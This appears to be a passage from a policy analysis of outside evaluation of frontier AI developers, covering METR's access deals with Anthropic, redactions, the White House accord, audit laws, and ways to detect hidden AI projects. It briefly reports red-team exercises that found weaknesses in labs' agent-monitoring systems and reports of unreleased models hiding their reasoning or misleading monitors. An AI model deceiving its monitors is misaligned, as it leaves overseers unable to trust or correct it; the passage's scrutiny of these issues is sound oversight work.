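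METR's stress tests give developers more concrete help than a judgement about overall risk. In March, a METR employee spent three weeks trying to get past some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor and contain its own AI agents. In October, METR reported a similar exercise at OpenAI by one person from METR and one from Redwood Research. The testers found new vulnerabilities in both exercises. The developers might eventually have found these themselves, but a specific vulnerability gives them something to fix at once, instead of a risk rating of "low" or "very low" that they can dispute for months.

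### Deeper access and heavier redaction

On 5 November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) examined another part of the August report, on the danger that AI could speed up AI research so much that extremely capable models arrive suddenly. In May, METR (2026) had found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion that this risk was very low. For the new review, Anthropic shared a private version of the report and extensive internal data. METR agreed that the risk from the models available on 15 July had been low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

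METR published a longer study of AI-driven research at Anthropic alongside the review. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the study found capabilities advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to three times. METR's researchers had not expected much acceleration but changed their minds after seeing records that outsiders couldn't, which is good evidence that access to such records matters.

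But Anthropic removed some of the findings that had most influenced METR's conclusions, including the analysis of what might slow the acceleration. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other AI developers, according to *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, uncutnews.ch's German repost of METR's text. METR acknowledged in the same text that the public would have to rely on METR's judgement far more than was ideal.

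Anthropic removed nothing in October, when METR's reviewers saw little, but removed much of the evidence in November, when METR saw a great deal. An evaluator with deep access learns things that would be useful to a competitor, and some of them are also the best evidence of danger. The race models leave out this drawback of rivalry. A lone developer would still have to keep secrets from criminals and hostile states, but no competitor could gain from its published audit.

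Anthropic decides whether its models have crossed its own threshold, and if METR disagrees, it can only say so publicly.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page document that President Trump called "morally binding". The accord calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). According to NPR, it also includes a pledge to monitor what AI systems can do and whether they follow human intentions.

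Monitoring is the closest of these controls to the model. A developer can watch its systems continuously and stop a dangerous run, as OpenAI eventually did in September. But the leading developers already monitored their models, and the accord lets them decide how well to do it.

A board can overrule the chief executive, but directors depend largely on managers for information. They must also consider the company's commercial interests, which may conflict with a long delay.

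The outside layer requires each company to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" on assessing its safety practices. A company needs only one of these, though they may do different work. An auditor might check whether the company kept its promises, while an evaluator might test whether a model can help make a weapon. A company could therefore claim to have met the pledge by hiring an auditor to check its promises, even if no one ran such tests.

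The accord leaves the choice of auditor to the companies. A week later, evaluators were still negotiating over what they could publish, so the accord evidently hadn't settled that. The reported terms set no deadline for an audit and no penalty for not having one. Amodei told reporters the accord was only "a start", and it mentions possible future "laws or regulations". David Sacks, the presidential adviser, treated the accord as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility.

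The accord probably changed little at Anthropic and OpenAI, which had promised earlier that month to admit outside evaluators. Google and Meta had let METR examine internal models in the spring. It could matter more for xAI, which is not on METR's list of past partners and had the worst record of the signatories in the Future of Life Institute's index.

### How far the promises of embedded evaluators have got

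In his September essay, Amodei promised that embedded evaluators could publish their main findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI soon endorsed "editorial independence". Yet on 5 October Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, two people told Reuters for *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. Anthropic replied that this did not describe all of its discussions. By 8 October it had apparently softened its position in talks with some evaluators. OpenAI said it wanted only to remove confidential information, not to approve whole reports.

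A week later Anthropic announced its terms with METR. Six METR employees now have company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models. Anthropic cannot veto their findings about risks, incidents and its practices, but it can require narrow redactions. METR may publicly question these redactions but may not reveal what they cover.

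Anthropic is developing three levels of access:

| Level | What the evaluator can examine | Publication | Evaluator named so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A narrow question | Only with Anthropic's approval | SecureBio |
| 2 | More information | No approval needed, but Anthropic may redact | None |
| 3 | Roughly what an employee can see | Similar to level 2 | METR |

The levels matter in SecureBio's case because it needs Anthropic's permission to publish, whereas METR did not need permission to publish its views on automated research. SecureBio is reviewing the August report's chapter on chemical and biological weapons, which The Next Web considered the most serious part of the document. In that chapter Anthropic disclosed, to its credit, that its filters against biological weapons had not covered 133 million chats with contractors over about 11 months. Anthropic has said it will consider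 giving SecureBio more access and freedom after this review.

Faculty was the first embedded evaluator Anthropic named, on 18 September, but the partnership was still at an early stage in mid-October. If Mowshowitz is right that OpenAI's November agreements fell short of employee-level access, OpenAI is still behind Anthropic on this point. By December, then, Anthropic had carried out its pledge with one evaluator, and OpenAI had only partly carried out its own.

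Gyges wrote a month before METR's terms became public, and the terms address some of his criticism. METR can now publish over Anthropic's objections, and its reviews have been blunt. But the terms don't resolve his complaint about authority. Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks, but Anthropic could end METR's access, while a bank can't remove its supervisors. Six people also can't watch everything at a company that runs hundreds of millions of AI conversations and tests.

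### What the law requires

Kokotajlo and others want laws that make outside evaluations compulsory. In July, Governor JB Pritzker of Illinois signed SB 315. From January 2028, it will require frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to commission independent compliance audits and publish summaries (MINT Research, *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance*, 2026). NPR reported in the autumn that no laws required outside evaluations, which was true only of laws already in force.

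The Illinois law makes outside audits mandatory instead of voluntary, so auditors won't have to worry that criticizing a developer will lead it to stop outside audits altogether. But a developer that commissions its own auditor can still hire a more lenient one next time. A compliance audit also checks whether a company has followed its rules, so a company with weak rules can pass.

California's SB 53 requires large developers to disclose how much outside evaluators took part in their risk assessments, but does not require them to use any. The European Union's AI Act recommends outside evaluation without requiring it. Developers can show that they comply with the act by signing the EU's code of practice, which commits them to having qualified outsiders evaluate their riskiest models unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or they have searched and found no suitable evaluator.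 Because there are few qualified evaluators, a developer might use the second exception quite often.

| | Is an outside check compulsory? | Who chooses the evaluator? |
|---|---|---|
| White House accord | No, companies have pledged it | The developer |
| Illinois SB 315 | Yes, from 2028, for developers above $500 million in revenue | The developer |
| California SB 53 | No, but developers must disclose how far they used one | The developer |
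| EU code of practice | For companies that sign, with exceptions | The developer |

Congress could change these rules. Anthropic wrote a variation on the federal FRONTIER Act bill and shared it with Congress. After the draft leaked, Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, judged it stronger than the original in some ways and weaker in others. It would have overridden so much state law that he did not think it clearly better than passing nothing. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI also objected that the draft would make it very hard for the government to block a dangerous model. Amodei conceded that Anthropic could have handled the draft better. If a federal law overrode the Illinois audit requirement without replacing it, the first compulsory audits of frontier developers in the United States might never happen.

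### Would competing evaluators be stricter?

Garages in New York passed more cars at inspection when they had more competitors nearby, while the effects of competition among rating agencies were more mixed. For AI evaluators, the effect of competition depends largely on what a developer is required to do when it receives an unfavourable result.

Suppose, for illustration, that each evaluator has a 20% chance of approving an unsafe model and that their errors are independent. If a developer can try three evaluators and use the most favourable result, the chance that at least one approves the model is 49%. If the developer needs approval from all three, the chance falls to 0.8%. Whether extra evaluators strengthen or weaken the check therefore depends on whether the developer can choose among their results. Requiring developers to announce every evaluation before it starts would make unfavourable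 results harder to hide.

Anthropic's terms could encourage new evaluators to be lenient. It told Reuters that evaluators it has worked with before control their own methods and conclusions, but that it reserves the right to approve reports by new ones while they learn how its models work. A new evaluator therefore has to build a relationship with Anthropic before it can freely criticise the company. Anthropic has a reason to check new evaluators' work, because inexperienced evaluators make more mistakes, but it could correct errors by commenting on a draft or publishing a reply instead.

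Accenture's position is even more awkward. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for its evaluations, and that Accenture is also the largest corporate user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. For a firm of Accenture's size, the evaluation fees may matter less than staying on good terms with the supplier of a tool its staff rely on. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) rules out evaluators that depend on the company financially or operationally. Accenture does not appear to fully meet that standard.

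Rivalry between developers could also give evaluators more bargaining power. If OpenAI and Anthropic both want a respected name on their assessments, the evaluator can refuse bad terms from one and work with the other. METR may have had some of this leverage in October. The day before Anthropic announced its terms, METR publicly asked developers to allow private interviews with staff, timely publication and openness about redactions. Only a few evaluators have that kind of reputation, though, and one measure under discussion would weaken even their position. To protect trade secrets, an embedded evaluator might have to agree not to work at a second developer at the same time, which would make it much harder to refuse the first developer's terms.

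### Taking the choice away from developers

Anthropic has said that funding should come from a shared pool or from government, but that neither exists yet. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building up evaluation, according to *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Anthropic's share averages at least $200 million a year, almost three times everything METR raised in six months. So the industry can afford a pool. If four developers each paid $50 million a year into a fund they did not control, the fund would also have $200 million a year.

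Evaluators would still worry about losing access, so the body that runs the fund would also have to assign them, and developers would have to admit whoever it sent. This would probably require a law. The body could keep separate lists of evaluators for biology, hacking and loss of control, and give evaluators fixed terms so that no developer could reward or punish them by deciding whether to renew a contract. With only a handful of qualified teams on each list, a developer would often know who was coming, but it couldn't turn them away.

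Some practical problems have partial solutions. Evaluators have agreed on a voluntary standard, AEF-1, under which they disclose their working conditions and conflicts of interest. Miles Brundage, formerly of OpenAI, launched the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) in January 2026. It has defined four levels of assurance, so that an audit based on deep access doesn't carry the same label as a quick review. In a pilot involving Google DeepMind, Google couldn't see the evaluator's test questions, an arrangement that stops a developer from preparing its model for them.

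Redactions are a harder problem. A government office with staff cleared to see trade secrets could read the complete reports and decide whether each removal was justified, so the public wouldn't have to rely on the developer's word. METR's November report would have been a good first case, because the material Anthropic removed could help a competitor and was also much of the basis for METR's conclusions.

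## Finding projects that are kept hidden

Outsiders need access to learn about a known developer's internal models, and they can ask for it. METR, for example, can ask to see Anthropic's unreleased models. But nobody can ask to inspect a project they have never heard of, so outsiders need traces that its owners failed to hide in order to find it.

### Unreleased models at known developers

In June 2024 Mira Murati, then OpenAI's technology chief, said that the models in its labs were "not that far ahead" of those the public could use for free, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI CTO dampens expectations of radically improved AI models*. By late 2026 the gap looked much larger. An unreleased version of Claude helped an Anthropic mathematician prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers. An unreleased OpenAI model helped produce proofs for hundreds of other problems, according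 to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic, OpenAI grapple with unreleased AI models, Axios reports*. These results are strong evidence of a gap in mathematics, but not necessarily of an equal gap in hacking or biology.

On 24 November Axios published an account of these internal models, based on more than two dozen sources. Some models had hidden how they reached their answers or given misleading explanations to satisfy the people monitoring them, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*. Business Today's *'Stop training new models'* reports that some employees wanted their companies to stop training new models.

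The developers announced the proofs themselves, but the public learned of the deception largely from leaks. Rivalry may help explain the difference. A developer gains prestige by announcing that its unreleased model solved a famous problem, but gains nothing by announcing that the model deceives its monitors.

*AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) warned that developers might run internal models with fewer safety constraints than public ones, but called this speculative because outsiders could see so little. OpenAI now requires its own safety reviews before staff use a new model, which partly addresses the concern.

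Caution about releases can also keep more powerful models out of public view. A watchdog that persuades a developer to hold a model back protects people from misuse by customers, but the developer can still use the model for its own research. As an Anthropic spokesperson told Axios, "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) points out that this internal use affects which public models come next and how soon.

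California's SB 53 gives the state some information about hidden projects. Large developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they specify in writing, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). The public doesn't see these summaries because they are confidential, according to Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead Of California's Transparency In Frontier Artificial Intelligence*. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* warns that unclear boundaries between exempt "research" and regulated "deployment" could let developers avoid some duties.

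Developers must report certain accidents within 15 days. But loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or injury, so an attack like the one on Hugging Face might not qualify on that ground. In September, Governor Gavin Newsom asked state agencies to propose compulsory outside evaluators and wider reporting that would cover such attacks, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). European reporting rules may not cover unreleased models.

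### Satellite images

A secret project might belong to a state and never appear in any company's records. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, compares such a project to the Manhattan Project, the secret American programme that built the first atomic bombs. Research on finding these projects mostly assumes an international agreement limiting AI development, but the physical signals would be the same without one.

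Large data centres are the easiest part to see. Epoch AI uses satellite images to follow their construction, then counts cooling units and fans to estimate how much power the computers inside can use. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, examine how small a site can be before this kind of search fails. They measure sites by the number of Nvidia H100s, a common AI chip, that would provide the same computing power:

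| Size in H100s | Power | What a satellite could see |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | Cooling towers or large chiller plants, unusual on a building this small |
| 1,000 | About 1 megawatt | Air-cooled chillers like those at hospitals and supermarkets |
| 100 | About 0.1 megawatts | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning |

In one test, an image classifier found every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones. Because the sample included so few small sites, the true limit could be somewhat different, and intelligence agencies may do better. But the test sites weren't disguised. Koopmanschap and Barten think that if a state actively hides its data centre, nobody can rule out a site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, although the larger size would be difficult to conceal.

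A 10-megawatt site would have about a sixtieth of the capacity that OpenAI had at the end of 2024. Satellites would therefore probably reveal an undisguised attempt to match a leading developer. They are much less useful for finding a small research group. According to an analysis Scher cites, researchers developed around half of the algorithmic improvements in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 with less computing power than eight H100 chips provide. Scher knows of no method that could find every cluster of that size. However, many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so a group that wanted to lead the field would eventually need more chips.

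Finding a building also doesn't reveal what happens inside. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* quotes Epoch AI's website, where the group acknowledges that even a perfect analysis of a data centre could leave the group "in the dark about who uses it". A secret project could rent computers in a data centre that everyone knows about.

### Electricity and chips

A data centre uses a lot of electricity at a nearly constant rate. So do cryptocurrency mines, smelters and paper mills, so electricity records can help list suspect sites but can't identify which ones are AI projects. A state could also avoid the public grid by generating its own power. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) calculates that 100,000 H100s need about 130 megawatts, which the reactors on some aircraft carriers could supply.

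Power meters are more useful at sites that inspectors already know about. During training, thousands of chips compute together and then pause to exchange results about once a second, so the site's power use rises and falls in a rhythm. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, simulated a meter outside the operator's control. It detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs, with a false alarm rate of 1%. The best disguise they found hid the rhythm in up to 73% of five-minute observations, but the meter still caught at least 87% of disguised runs over a day. In small-scale training, this disguise required 93% to 267% more computing power to get the same result.

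Kimpson and colleagues haven't tested the method on a real data centre, and other machines with a similar rhythm could cause false detections. If it works, it could show whether a known developer is keeping a promise to pause. That would make joint restraint easier, since developers in Fudenberg and Koh's model are tempted to break such promises when progress is hidden.

Governments could use chip sales to find projects that satellites miss. Very few companies make advanced AI chips and their memory, so governments could track new chips from the factory. Chips already sold are harder to account for. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. They expect further work could trace many of the others and leave about a million untraced, which would be a rough upper limit on the size of the largest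 hidden cluster.

Smuggling can move large amounts of computing power without being noticed. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central figure is about equal to xAI's computing power at the time. It depends on a guess that journalists and authorities detect about 25% of diverted chips, and Epoch AI considers anything from 10% to 80% plausible.

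Trade records can also point to hidden projects. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. The gap may reflect chip smuggling, but smuggled chips don't prove that a secret AI project exists. One broker, for example, arranged a $120 million order for a maker of electrical appliances.

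### Staff movements and leaks

Scher estimates that thousands to tens of thousands of people have the skills that matter for frontier AI. In such a small field, colleagues and recruiters would probably notice if dozens of prominent researchers left their jobs and stopped publishing. A company or government laboratory that already employed the right people could avoid notice by moving them to a secret project without changing their job titles.

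Those people could also reveal the project, by accident or on purpose. Suppose that each of n insiders has the same chance p of exposing it in a year, whatever the others do. The project stays secret for t years only if no insider exposes it in any of those years, which has probability (1 − p)^(nt). Over two years, nt is 100 with 50 insiders and 2,000 with 1,000 insiders.

To see which values of p are realistic, it helps to look at past secrets. Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, estimated a yearly rate of about 0.0004% per person for the US National Security Agency's (NSA) mass surveillance and 0.0245% for faulty forensic work at the FBI. The table gives the chance that a project stays secret for two years at these rates and at two higher ones:

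| Insiders | p = 0.0004% (NSA) | p = 0.0245% (FBI) | p = 0.1% | p = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | Over 99.9% | 98% | 90% | 37% |
| 1,000 | 99% | 61% | 14% | About 2 in a billion |

A project with 1,000 insiders is almost certain to be exposed if p is 1%, but will probably stay secret at either of Grimes's rates. His rates may be too low, because he deliberately overcounted insiders, for example by including all 30,000 NSA employees. They may also be too high, because he studied only secrets that came out. Unlike the simple formula above, his own limits expected leaks to one a year, so it would give even the project most likely to leak in the table a 14% chance of staying secret.

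The assumption of independence is a bigger problem, because insiders share an employer, a culture and often a belief in the project. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the whole staff is completely loyal and a 50% chance that each person has a 0.2% yearly chance of exposing the project. The average yearly chance per person is still 0.1%. But a project with 1,000 insiders has a 51% chance of staying secret for two years, compared with 14% if each insider independently had a 0.1% yearly chance of exposing it, because in half of all cases nobody would leak, however large the staff.

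Fear has a similar effect, since one dismissal can silence many people at once. Legal protection and rewards can have the opposite effect. An accident could also alarm the whole staff, making a project that had stayed secret for years suddenly likely to leak.

Automation reduces the number of insiders. If AI agents let 50 people do the work of 1,000, the chance of secrecy at p = 0.1% rises from 14% to 90%. Agents could in principle raise the alarm themselves, but outside investigators found no agent that tried to warn a person about the attack on Hugging Face. Managers can get a similar effect by splitting up the work so that only 50 of 1,000 employees know its purpose. RAND describes this practice, compartmentalisation, as a core principle for protecting AI secrets, but it can also hide dangers from people who might report them.

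Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, think whistleblower programmes are simple enough to set up now, but that their effectiveness is unclear because it depends on the "number and loyalty of accomplices". Scher suggests offering asylum to whistleblowers and their families, which would matter most in countries where exposing a state project could lead to prison.

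### Intelligence services

Spies can combine these signals with intercepted messages and payment records. Scher compares the task to past searches for secret weapons programmes but thinks AI research is harder to find, because chips and data centres are its only inputs with a notable physical footprint and research needs relatively few chips. A state could also split its training among many small sites. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) argues that inspecting even one such site could expose the rest, and that audits could reveal suspicious chip purchases. But it concludes that no single tool would defeat a determined state.

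A government that uses intelligence to issue a public warning may also reveal how it got that intelligence, and other countries may not believe evidence they can't check.

### What a rival does with a secret

Competitors have good reason to look for each other's hidden projects, because a surprise could take away their lead. They also hear things from customers, suppliers and job applicants that other outsiders don't. When staff move between developers, more people know about each one's plans. But a rival that discovers something valuable usually gains more by copying it than by telling the public.

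The Manhattan Project is the clearest example. According to *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance*, Soviet spies obtained information about the design of the plutonium bomb and the enrichment of uranium, which most likely sped up the Soviet programme. The project's American leaders had prioritised avoiding political oversight at home over stopping spies. As a result, the Soviet Union learned details that most members of Congress did not, and it responded by building its own bomb.

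A company might behave differently from a wartime government, because it could report a competitor to a regulator and perhaps force the competitor to stop. But it might have to admit that it got the information from a former employee bound by a confidentiality agreement, and any new rules would probably apply to it as well. The main revelations about dangerous internal models in 2026 came from a victim, employees, journalists, METR and the developers. There is no public evidence that a rival's investigation exposed any of these models.

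Additional projects also give watchdogs more to find. Suppose, for illustration, that each secret project has a 70% chance of being exposed, independently of the others. A single project then has a 30% chance of staying hidden. With three projects, the chance that at least one is exposed rises to 97%, but the chance that all three are exposed is only 34%. The average number that stay hidden triples, from 0.3 to 0.9, so it would be a mistake to treat the first exposure as proof that competition brings secrets out.

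Legitimate developers also make secret ones harder to find. If only one organisation had permission to build frontier models, an unexplained order for 50,000 chips would look suspicious. When dozens of companies place such orders, investigators need to know who owns the chips and how they use them, and the companies have commercial reasons to withhold that information.
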